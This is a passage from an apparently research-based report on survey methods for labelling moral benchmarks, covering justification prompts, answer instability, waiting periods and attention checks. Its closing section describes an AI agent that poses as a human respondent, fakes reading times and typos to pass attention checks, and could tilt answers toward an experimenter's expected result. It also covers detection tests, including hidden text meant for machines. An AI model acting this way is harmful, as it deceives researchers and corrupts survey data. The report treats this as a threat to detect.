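Sensitivity to norms (N) rose significantly every time. Sensitivity to consequences (C) rose significantly only among the students, although the dual-process model, which holds that deliberate reasoning produces utilitarian answers, predicts that it should rise. The general preference for inaction or action (I) shifted towards action among the crowdworkers, though not quite significantly, and towards inaction among the students. It didn't change in the pooled data. These results are inconsistent partly because I is hard to measure. Gawronski and Ng report a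 retest correlation of only 0.41 for it over a month, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. A research team that had run only one of these experiments could easily have published a wrong conclusion about whether reasons make people more willing to act.

The British experiment had a third group, which took a moment to think about gut reactions instead of reasons. Their N was 0.59, no higher than that of people who followed their gut. The groups also spent about the same time on the dilemmas, so the difference seems to have come from what people thought about rather than how long they thought.

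For someone labelling a benchmark, the approval rates matter more than the parameters. The pooled averages were:

| Type of dilemma | Not asked for reasons | Asked for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, benefits exceed costs | 41% | 39% |
| Forbidden act, costs exceed benefits | 15% | 13% |
| Required act, benefits exceed costs | 83% | 85% |
| Required act, costs exceed benefits | 56% | 58% |

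Every average rate moved by about two points, which would reverse a majority verdict only on an almost evenly split item. Individual scenarios may have moved more. Nobody in the experiments deliberated with others, so it's also unknown whether the shift brought answers closer to those that deliberation would produce.

Asking "Would you do it?" instead of "Is it acceptable?" lowers sensitivity to norms by about as much as thinking about reasons raises it, according to a meta-analysis by Gawronski and Ng. A benchmark team should settle the wording of the question before spending money on justification prompts.

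Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin dismissed the CNI model in 2020, objecting to its assumptions and the dilemmas it relies on. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied the same year in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Ng and colleagues checked their own result by leaving out five questionable scenarios and by calculating the parameters in other ways. The effect on norms remained, but it was much smaller in some of these checks.

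Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, object that the model uses a single C for all four versions of a dilemma, even though benefits as different as preventing stomach cramps and preventing deaths are unlikely to sway people with equal probability. They also cite evidence that N depends on whether the norm forbids an act or requires one. Their alternative lets respondents skip a dilemma when they can't decide, and they find evidence in favour of this format. Benchmark teams could offer a skip option whether or not they accept the model, since it would keep some random answers out of the labels.

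A more basic problem with using these experiments to support a reasons-first prompt is that Ng and colleagues told the reasons groups they would have to explain their answers at the end, and told everyone else they wouldn't. The reasons groups were therefore both thinking of reasons and expecting someone to read their explanations.

### Who will read the answer

Respondents' expectation that someone will read their answers could by itself explain the rise in norm sensitivity. Ng and colleagues note that people think better of those who follow moral norms than of those who break them for a greater good. In research with the CNI model, this good impression depends on a person's sensitivity to norms, not to consequences. People who worry more about making a bad impression also approve of fewer sacrifices. This last finding is only a correlation, and anxious people may differ in other ways, but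 we would expect it if some respondents choose answers partly to make a good impression.

Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain oneself accountability. Philip Tetlock, who did much of the early work on it, began from the assumption that people want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 paper. How they try to keep it depends on what they know. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on a wide range of social judgments and choices, and distinguished three reactions:

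- People who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, move towards those views.
- People who don't know the audience's views cannot do this, so they anticipate objections from several sides and think more self-critically.
- People who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own defence.

In the charity example, respondents who expect a fundraising manager to read their answers may become more tolerant of exaggeration. If they know nothing about the reader, they may consider what both a donor and the child's family would say. If they have already clicked "acceptable", they will probably justify that answer.

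Lerner and Tetlock conclude that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached their answer than in what it was. The accuracy condition is hard to apply to a moral question with no agreed answer. The nearest equivalent may be a reader who checks whether the respondent understood the scenario and dealt with the obvious objections.

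Outside these conditions, accountability can do harm. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other bad effects, including more age stereotyping. Tetlock told Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability nearly always changes people's decisions but does not always improve them.

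Crowdworkers know that the researcher can reject their work, so they may try to guess which answers will get them paid.

### A rule for surveys, and an objection

These findings suggest telling respondents, before the first scenario, that someone whose opinions they won't learn will read how they reasoned. They also suggest asking for considerations on both sides before accepting an answer, and making clear that payment doesn't depend on which answer respondents give. Ng and colleagues asked only for reasons that would justify the answer, and a respondent can satisfy that request with a one-sided case. No experiment described here has tested all these steps together. The promise that someone will read the reasoning also has to be true, but a team could keep it cheaply by having other annotators read a sample of the explanations.

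One objection is that respondents always have some idea of who is reading. They see a university's name on the consent form, and they may assume that academics disapprove of eating meat or of harsh punishment. They would then treat an undisclosed reader as an audience with known views. If most of them make the same guess, their answers will lean the same way, and recruiting more respondents won't remove the bias.

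Researchers also read the snap answers in ordinary surveys, so some of this bias is already in the baseline. But a prompt that reminds respondents someone will read their answers could easily make the bias worse.

A stronger reply is that an audience is part of what the survey is meant to imitate. Participants in a deliberative poll have to justify their views to fellow citizens, and Landemore and Mercier think people reason better alone when they expect to defend their views. Lerner and Tetlock recommend treating thought as an internalised dialogue. If they are right, removing every imagined listener would be neither possible nor desirable. The danger is an audience whose members all seem to hold the same view. Researchers could reduce this danger by telling respondents, truthfully, that several people who disagree with one another about such questions will read their explanations. This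 departs from Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown, but it leaves respondents with no single view to move towards.

Whether that is enough can be tested by random assignment. Suppose the charity item produces these invented averages, where 10 means "always acceptable":

| What respondents do before answering | Average |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 6.2 |
| Write reasons that nobody will read | 5.8 |
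| Write reasons for a reader with undisclosed views | 5.2 |
| Write reasons for a fundraising manager | 6.6 |
| Write reasons for a consumer watchdog | 5.1 |

Writing reasons in private lowers the average by 0.4, and adding an undisclosed reader lowers it by another 0.6. The averages for the two described readers differ by 1.5 points, so respondents adjust to their audience on this question. The undisclosed reader's average is almost the same as the watchdog's, which suggests that respondents imagined a disapproving reader, but harder thinking could also have lowered the average by 0.6. Because the cause is uncertain, the private version is the safer source of a label until somebody deliberates on the item. If private reasons and an undisclosed reader gave the same average, the objection would be much weaker for that item.

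The private condition would also separate thinking of reasons from expecting to explain them, which Ng and colleagues' experiments could not do. But some respondents won't believe that nobody will read what they type.

Justification prompts depend on respondents writing their own reasons. People can now paste a scenario into a language model and submit its explanation, which may be fluent and balanced even if they never considered it. Isler and Yilmaz published their results in October 2022, before chatbots made this easy, so the small benefit they found may be smaller today. Asking for less text can make cheating less tempting. In two of their experiments, Ng and colleagues had people think about reasons throughout but explain only five of their 48 answers, chosen at random at the end, so respondents had to be ready to explain any answer but had little to write.

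## Waiting days and asking again

A survey can also leave people alone with a question for days, for one of two purposes. In a retest, people answer the same question twice, days apart, which shows how much their answers vary when nobody has tried to change them. In a delay experiment, people hear the question but don't answer until the next day or later, and the researcher compares their answers with those of people who answered at once.

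Reasoned changes and noise are easy to confuse in a retest. People may change their answer because they have thought of, read or heard something that bears on the question, or because they were tired, misread the scenario or were nearly indifferent all along. The retests described here used sacrificial dilemmas and choices between patients. The delay experiments mostly concerned purchases and bargaining over money, which are less like the questions in a moral benchmark.

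### Six dilemmas, asked three times

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) recruited 461 people online, nearly all British. In each of six dilemmas, participants judged whether someone should cause one person's death to save five. They answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at 4. Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the scenarios harder to recognise. Excluding people who failed an attention check, 288 completed two waves, and 241 of them completed a third after another six to eight days.

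| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Changed their rating | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

These figures compare the first two waves. Between those waves, 54% of people reversed on at least one dilemma. The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale with a range of six, so they were not just small shifts across the midpoint. Between the second and third waves, the overall correlation was 0.74, 43% of ratings changed and 12% reversed.

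The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation. This can happen when most people give similar ratings, because a correlation depends on differences between people. The reversal rate is more useful for labelling. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that psychologists often accept a retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, but that a researcher who classified people by a single dilemma would put about one in seven in a different category a week later.

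An earlier retest produced the same correlation. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults twice. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas at least eight days apart, and the correlation was 0.66. But this correlation used each person's average over the five dilemmas, and averaging usually removes some of the noise, so answers to single dilemmas were probably less stable than in the later study.

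### Whether people had reasons

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested in three ways whether people changed their answers because they had thought carefully, and each result counted against this explanation. If it were right, the instability would be good news, because the later answers would be the more considered ones.

They first checked whether the changes lasted, as one would expect if people had found good reasons for them. Between the second and third waves, the odds of reversing on a dilemma were about five times as high for people who had already reversed on it as for those who had not. A second reversal returns a person to their original side.

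Converted roughly into percentages, about a third of those who had reversed went back, compared with 9% of the others. Pure noise would produce a somewhat higher figure. Suppose a person approves with a fixed probability *p* each time, like a weighted coin. The chance that their first two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that the third answer then returns to the first is

*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)

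So if reversals were only noise, half of them would be undone the next time people were asked, however strongly people lean, or slightly fewer if some choose "Neither". One third is closer to half than to 9%, which suggests that most reversals were noise, though a minority may have lasted.

The second test was whether traits linked to reflection predicted who would change a rating. Participants completed scales of open-minded thinking and enjoyment of mental effort, and solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of the three scores predicted who would change a rating, though two weakly predicted reversals, in opposite directions. This is the least convincing of the tests, because reflective people may have done their thinking before the first answer and so had less reason to change it later. The scale for enjoyment of mental effort was also unreliable in this sample.

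Finally, when the researchers asked directly, almost half of participants (46%) said they had thought about or discussed at least one of the dilemmas outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. That 16% of participants made 17% of the rating changes between the first two waves and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their answers hardly more often than everyone else. Some of them had not changed any rating.

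Nobody had asked the participants to reflect between sessions, and more than half did not. The study is therefore good evidence about noise, but it doesn't show what would happen if people spent the week thinking about a question they knew they had to answer.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kind of data researchers collect to train algorithms shows similar instability. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The larger of the two studies had usable data from 52 participants.

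On the three repeated pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people chose the same patient more than 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they made their own more frequent choice 86 to 88% of the time. The reversal rate, meaning the chance that a person's answers on two occasions differ, is higher than 12 to 14%. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some participants never changed their answer and others changed it constantly, which lowers the rate for the whole group to about 20% on the most evenly divided pair.

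On that pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People also wavered more when the two patients came out nearly equal on the features they usually cared about. These are only correlations, but they fit the earlier evidence that people change their answers to dilemmas when they feel torn.

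Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions each. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on some of each person's choices to predict the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

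Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have become tired and started looking only at the most important features. The first would be a reason to prefer their later answers, and the second a reason to prefer their earlier ones. Both would produce the same choices, and both could last, so even a lasting change may not be a reasoned one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

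### What switching does to a label

Suppose that 60 of 100 people approve of an act, and that 14 of the 100 reverse their answer a week later. The label depends on which way they go:

| Approval to disapproval | Disapproval to approval | Approve a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 54 |
| 13 | 1 | 48 |

The reversal rate is 14% in every row, but the switches cancel out in the first row and flip the majority verdict in the last. A study that reports only how many people changed their answers therefore can't show whether the labels would change.

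If people answer equally carelessly on both occasions, noise switches about as many answers one way as the other, though rarely exactly as many. When each of 14 switchers is equally likely to go in either direction, the number who approve usually ends up within about seven of where it began. A label based on 60% approval is therefore fairly safe, but one based on 53% would flip about one time in five. Boerstler and colleagues found that participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time in one pair, and they warn against treating that as a clear preference.

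Individual reversals are much less likely to cancel out in a small panel. If each of three annotators had a 14% chance of reversing, a two-to-one verdict would flip 23% of the time and a unanimous one 5% of the time. The 23% figure is probably too low, since people waver more on contested items.

Noise can also distort a label without changing it from one week to the next. If 70 of 100 people lean towards approval, but everyone has a 10% chance of giving the answer they don't mean, an average of 66 people (63 + 3) will approve in each week. The two results match, but both are four points too low. This hardly matters for a majority verdict, but it matters if the label is the whole distribution of answers.

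### A night to think about a price

The best evidence on waiting as a treatment comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something they can't currently buy. *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) combined four such experiments, on cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam. Interviewers described a vaccine to everyone. Some people answered straight away. Others had the night to think about it, were encouraged to talk to their families, and answered when the interviewer came back.

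People given a night to think would pay about 40% less on average for their own vaccine, though not every individual comparison was statistically significant. They spent a median of 20 minutes thinking, and 69% discussed the decision with their spouse. Conversation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because demand was also lower among those who had talked to nobody.

Earlier experiments that Cook and colleagues review mostly agree. Nigerian households given a night to think would pay about a third less for water connections, but a night's thought had no robust effect on demand for sanitation in Ghana. Svedsater (2007) came closer to a moral question in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, asking 111 students in London about donating to an environmental programme. Those who had a week to consider offered less and were less uncertain.

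Some evidence suggests that the delayed answers were better as well as lower. In the Vietnamese experiment, in the city of Hue, Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007, *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*) looked for contradictions, such as preferring one vaccine and then choosing the other when the same choice came up again. Of the 200 people who answered at once, 22 contradicted themselves, compared with 14 of the 200 who had the night to think. The difference is only weakly significant. In the Philippines, people offered more if the interviewer began with a high price, and a night's thought removed this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no such benefit from reflection among the philosophers they studied.

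A weakness in the experiments may have exaggerated the drop. In Hue, interviewers finished all the immediate interviews before starting the overnight ones, so anything that happened in between could have affected the comparison. Also, 26% of the immediate group had been to university, compared with 11% of the overnight group, and better-educated people were generally willing to pay more.

The 40% figure is also unlikely to apply to moral questions. Cook and colleagues suggest several explanations for it, including that people remember overnight what else they need to buy, and that they feel less pressure to please the interviewer once the interviewer has left. Judging whether a charity may exaggerate a child's story doesn't involve a household budget, and an online survey has no interviewer.

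A more useful lesson for survey design is that people may need a night to think before they first answer. In Hue, 37 of the 200 people who answered at once refused both vaccines in every choice. Interviewers left the cards with them overnight so they could revise their answers, and the next day 34 still refused every time. Among the 200 people who had the night to think before answering, 56 refused every time. Some of that gap may come from the difference in education, but it fits the finding that people seldom abandon a moral choice once they have made it, even when they see only reasons against it. A retest could therefore underestimate the effect of waiting.

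According to Cook and colleagues, Macmillan and others compared individual interviews about conserving wild geese with groups that discussed the question, took a week to think, and met again. Average willingness to pay was two to four times as high in the interviews. This difference and the 40% drop after a night alone come from different goods in different countries, so they can't be used to calculate how much of deliberation's effect a wait alone recovers. The groups also had both a week to think and a discussion, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

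### Cooling off after an unfair offer

Cooling-off experiments test whether waiting changes decisions people make in anger. They use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, but many people still reject unfair offers.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the ultimatum game online with 1,250 participants. After responding to an offer, people learned that they could reconsider 24 hours later. Among the 94 people offered two euros out of ten, rejections fell only from 40 to 37. When the stakes were lottery tickets for 500-euro prizes, rejections fell from 31 to 23 of 112, a statistically significant drop. No group could reconsider immediately, so some of the change may have come from the invitation to reconsider rather than the delay.

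In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) made people wait only about ten minutes, but before they gave any answer. The acceptance rate for offers of one or two euros out of ten rose from under 20% to between 65 and 75%. This effect is much larger, but only 42 people in each condition responded to offers, and few of them received low ones. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they only weakly support the idea that a wait works better before people commit to an answer.

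The later decisions may not be morally better. People are calmer, which brings their decisions closer to Rawls's considered judgments, but someone who accepts two euros still has a personal stake in the outcome, and a rejection can be a considered protest against unfairness. Respondents to a benchmark item usually aren't angry and have no money at stake, so a cooling-off period would probably change their answers less.

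### An experiment that would isolate waiting

None of these studies shows whether waiting moves answers to moral questions, or whether people need new information to think about while they wait. The first Dutch choice questionnaire gave people a briefing and up to a week at home, so its results don't separate the two either. An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could do so. The averages below are invented and use the earlier charity item, where 10 means "always acceptable":

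| | Answer at once | Answer three days later |
|---|---|---|
| **No briefing** | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| **Briefing** | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Here the wait lowers the average by 0.2 without a briefing and by 0.8 with one. The difference of 0.6 would suggest that waiting helps mainly when people have something to think about. If a fifth group deliberated on the item and ended at 4.0, the briefing and the wait together would have produced 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%, of deliberation's effect, compared with 36% for the briefing alone.

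The details matter as much as the four groups:

- Everyone reads the scenario in the first session. The delayed groups learn that they will have to answer in three days, but give no answer yet. Both briefed groups have the briefing in front of them when they answer, so that forgetting doesn't pass for reflection.
- The researchers stagger the start dates, so that immediate and delayed answers come in on the same days and at the same hours. Time of day can matter. In a survey of 524 students about paying for renewable energy, Dickinson and Whitehead (2015), in *Dubious and Dubiouser*, found that those who answered between midnight and 6 a.m. did not respond to price in the way economic theory requires.
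- The immediate groups also come back after three days and answer again. This measures noise, and it makes the two sessions equally demanding for everyone. The main comparison uses only people who return, and only the first answer that each of them gave.
- All four groups answer once more a week later. If about half of the reversals between a group's last two answers were undone in a further session, noise would be a sufficient explanation. Before each answer, people also note the considerations that weighed with them, because a lasting change could still come from fatigue.

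The experiment would have to be fairly large. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a waiting effect of 0.6 points on a single item takes about 390 people per group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points between the effects of waiting with and without a briefing takes about 780 per group. Using many items would reduce these numbers for estimating the average effect of waiting, but not for finding out which individual labels it changes.

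## Whether respondents read and understand briefings

Every informed survey depends on people reading what it shows them, and many do not. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested this in a German panel recruited at random from the population. They placed a text above a question about a hypothetical referendum on leaving the European Union. The text included a request, just before its last sentence, to click the logo in the corner of the page instead of answering the question. Each of the 4,026 respondents received one of four text lengths at random.

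| Length of text | Clicked the logo |
|---|---|
| 58 words (the request alone) | 79.4% |
| About 120 words | 64.9% |
| About 180 words | 57.5% |
| 347 words | 41.1% |

A briefing with a few arguments on each side easily reaches 347 words. Nearly all the evidence on reading comes from surveys about politics, policy and consumer products. Moral scenarios are usually shorter than policy briefings, but the arguments about them can be just as long.

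### What the checks detect

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the page | People who left too soon to have read the text | People who left the page open and did something else |
| A statement with one sensible answer, such as "I was born on 30 February" | People who click without reading the question | People who read the questions but skip the briefing |
| A request hidden in the text | People who never reached the request | People who read the text without understanding it |
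| A quiz on the content | People who did not take in the facts | People who guessed or already knew the answers |
| Two opposite statements in the same survey | People who agree with both | Inattentive people who happen to agree with only one |
| Eye tracking | Lines that a person never looked at | Whether the person understood the other lines |

Page time is the easiest measure to record because it adds nothing to the survey. Rettig and Blom compared it with their logo test, counting anyone who spent less than 0.3 seconds per word (200 words a minute) as inattentive. The two measures agreed on 83% of people. Another 10% clicked the logo but were counted as too fast, and 7% took long enough but didn't click. Highly educated people were overrepresented among the fast readers wrongly counted as inattentive, and people with little education were overrepresented among the slow readers who didn't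 click.

A hidden request is better evidence of reading, but it can wrongly flag respondents as inattentive when they see the request and deliberately ignore it. Quizzes come closest to measuring understanding, which is the purpose of a briefing, but a person can read carefully and still get the answer wrong. If researchers exclude such people, they will overestimate how well a complicated briefing works.

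Failure rates on attention checks vary widely, largely because some checks are much harder than others. Pew Research Center (2020) asked people which websites they used and included two that don't exist. At most 2% of any sample picked one. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, 2025) reports that 40% of about 194,000 respondents failed the checks in 66 surveys of volunteer panels between 2015 and 2019. The pass rate was 34% in one survey and 87% in another. More recently, Gallup applied 20 flags for suspicious answering behaviour, without adding trick questions. It found that 57% of its own panel passed all 20, compared with 38% of volunteers from other companies in spring 2025. YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* describes an experiment in which more people passed a check when it came late in the survey.

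Passing the usual checks doesn't guarantee attention either. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, studied large American political surveys from which the polling company had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or gave nonsensical replies. Between 4 and 6% of the remaining respondents supported two contradictory policies, such as always allowing abortion and banning it in all circumstances. Only about 2% contradicted themselves on both of the topics tested, so some people probably pay attention to one page and not the next. Passing an attention check early in a survey is therefore weak evidence that someone read a briefing later in it.

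### Getting more people to read

Shortening the text has the clearest support, because the German respondents differed only in how much they had to read. But a shorter briefing may leave out an argument that would have changed people's answers, so background should be cut before arguments.

Another option is to lock the page until respondents have had time to read it. Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014), in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, tried this on a Mexican consumer panel, with 200 to 250 people finishing in each group. One version based the lock on a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The other based it on a speed that each person had chosen as comfortable, which gave most people a longer lock. The table compares each version with a similar group that had no lock.

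| | Standard lock | Lock set by reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a hidden request, among those who finished | 24% → 34% | 30% → 36% |
| Abandoned the survey | 35% → 40% | 30% → 47% |
| Complained about the speed | 8% → 29% | 5% → 41% |
| Finished and followed the request, among all who started | 16% → 20% | 21% → 19% |

The last row, calculated from the first two, shows the lock's net effect after dropout. The standard version produced a few more attentive respondents for the same number of people recruited. The stricter version produced slightly fewer, because its gain in attention was too small to offset the dropout. Part of the apparent gain in attention in both versions may also come from impatient people leaving.

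Revilla and colleagues made the question, the answer options and the "next" button appear one after another. Fewer people then gave the same answer all the way down a list, and dropout didn't rise. It is unclear whether people read more, because the layout misled nearly everyone on the hidden request.

A quiz with feedback would send people who answer wrongly back to the paragraph they missed. According to Rettig and Blom, few researchers have made people retry a failed check, perhaps for fear of annoying them. Feedback may help only with the paragraph it concerns. When Blatte and Schaffner pointed out respondents' contradictory answers, those respondents paid no more attention during the rest of the survey.

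Researchers can also pay respondents for correct answers to a factual quiz. Payment raised scores on Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning puzzles, but it might not make people read a briefing, since they could search the text for the answers. Minozzi and colleagues combined video with a minimum time on the page, so their trial can't show which of the two helped people learn.

### Correcting for unread briefings

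Suppose that a briefing moves the average answer by 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a randomly assigned group that received no briefing. Only 60% of the people who received it read it. If an unread briefing has no effect, then

3 = 0.6 × effect on readers + 0.4 × 0

so the effect on readers is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. Statisticians use the same calculation in medical trials in which some patients don't take the drug.

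Dividing the average effect by the share of respondents who read the briefing gives the effect on readers only if the briefing didn't affect anyone else and the share is measured correctly. People who fail a reading check may still have skimmed the headings. If 60% pass, the average effect is 3 points, and the briefing moved those who failed by 1 point, the effect on readers would be (3 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 4.3 points, rather than 5. Reading is also hard to measure, and a check that misses some readers makes the estimated effect on readers too large. For the longest German text, 41% of people passed the logo test but only 32% passed the time limit, so a 3-point average effect would imply an effect on readers of about 7 points by the first measure and about 9 by the second.

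Correcting for people who didn't read the briefing changes the recovered share. In the charity example, the briefing recovered 30% of deliberation's effect (0.6 of 2.0 points). If 60% of people read it, the effect on readers was 1.0 point, or 50% of deliberation's effect. However, the corrected share applies only to the kind of people who read briefings. Those who skipped it might have been less open to persuasion, or might have had more to learn. A label is supposed to represent both groups, so getting more people to read is better than correcting for those who don't.

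Dividing by the reading rate also increases the margin of error. On the sale of state assets in Ireland, a ten-point error in the estimated effect of the briefing would change the recovered share by about 0.2. If only half of the information-only group read the papers, the same error would change the share for readers by about 0.4.

Unread briefings also make experiments more expensive, because more respondents are needed. The proposed experiment on waiting needed about 390 people per group to detect an effect of 0.6 points. If a briefing has that effect on readers but only 60% of people read it, the average effect shrinks to 0.36 points, and detecting it would take about 1,090 people per group.

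### Deleting people who fail

Many researchers simply delete inattentive respondents. Doing this after the briefing can ruin the comparison, because the control group had no briefing to skip and so keeps its inattentive members. In this invented example, the people who would skip the briefing start out with a higher average than those who would read it:

| | Without a briefing | With a briefing |
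|---|---|---|
| People who would read it (60%) | 50 | 55 |
| People who would skip it (40%) | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone | 54 | 57 |

Comparing everyone gives the average effect of 3 points, and the correction gives the true effect on readers, 5 points. If the researchers exclude the people who skipped the briefing, they compare 55 with 54 and report an effect of 1 point. If the briefing had no effect, they would compare 50 with 54 and report a drop of 4 points.

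Giving the control group a neutral text with its own check helps only if the same sort of people pass both checks. That is unlikely if one text is much longer, because reading falls steeply with length. A locked page can cause the same bias if it makes impatient people quit the briefed group but not the control group.

A safer approach is to test attention before assigning people to groups, using a text on another subject about as long as the briefing. Excluding those who fail then removes the same kinds of people from both groups. In the surveys Lundmark describes, the check came after the experimental procedure, so excluding those who failed could remove different kinds of people from each group. Even an early check changes the sample. Excluding people who failed the German logo test would have raised the proportion of women from 48 to 52% and of highly educated people from 33 to 36%. Rettig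 and Blom advise shortening the text instead.

### The Delft instrument

Researchers at Delft instead asked respondents how they experienced the survey. *It should be relevant, reliable and feasible* (De Ruijter, van Exel and Mouter, 2026) introduces FACE, a short questionnaire for choice experiments, including the participatory value evaluations that Mouter helped to run. From earlier research, the researchers collected nine qualities of a good survey, such as clarity, completeness and ease of reading, and wrote 14 statements about them. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree).

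In the first test, 1,020 Dutch people chose repeatedly between two packages of measures for a future pandemic and then rated the statements. The researchers dropped a statement about familiarity with the subject, because it was not closely related to the others. The remaining 13 fell into three groups:

- **Relevance** includes whether people found the choices clear, important and interesting, and whether they could concentrate on them.
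- **Reliability** includes whether they trusted the research and had the information they needed.
- **Feasibility** covers whether the choices were easy, whether people felt sure of them, and whether making them was unpleasant.

Some of the answers would help anyone writing a briefing find problems that a quiz would not reveal. About 23% of respondents thought relevant information was missing, and 26% felt that the research steered their choices in a certain direction.

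FACE is much weaker as a test of whether people read the material. It includes the statement "I have carefully read and included all information in my choices", and 84% agreed. People may say this because they believe it or because it sounds better than admitting they skimmed. People who answered the survey's separate control questions correctly rated the design more favourably, so the ratings carry some information. But less educated people also gave higher ratings, although they tend to do worse on comprehension checks. De Ruijter and colleagues call FACE a first version, and have since asked 16 people to think aloud while answering it to learn how they interpret the statements. A briefing survey could use FACE to find faults in the material, but would still need a quiz to measure what people learned.

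### AI agents that pass the checks

All these checks assume that a person is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent uses OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It takes on an invented person's age, education and income, and keeps track of its earlier answers. It waits as long as someone with that education would need to read each page, and types with plausible mistakes. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at 20 standard attention checks, and also correctly answered questions about a short text.

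Such an agent can distort the measured effect of a briefing as well as the pass rate. It correctly guessed the purpose of a political experiment 85% of the time in one version and 96% in another. An agent that recognises a briefing experiment could shift its answers in the direction the researcher seems to expect. This could create an effect that no human respondent showed, whereas unread briefings make an effect look too small.

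In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping a credible account on a panel that verifies identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood's demonstration of what an agent can do doesn't establish how many agents are on real panels.

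Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best estimate of how often AI agents answer online surveys, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best distinguished the two. These included typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, but not the ordinary attention check. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

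Not all of those failures came from AI agents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues flagged about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% at 12 other companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Gordon suspects scripted bots, because the flagged responses showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that other apparent bots are people abroad who know little English and answer surveys for money. A comprehension quiz should still catch many of these people and scripted bots.

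If agents can pass a reading check, making it harder raises their share of the remaining sample, because more humans fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents are agents that pass every check. If 41% of the 950 humans pass, as with the longest German text, about 390 humans remain. Deleting everyone who failed would raise the agents' share from 5% to 11%. The researcher would also overestimate how many people read the briefing.

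The effect on moral answers could be large. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22. The gap does not prove that machines gave the answers, because people who break the rules may find AI use more acceptable. Either way, including the flagged responses would have distorted a label based on the average.

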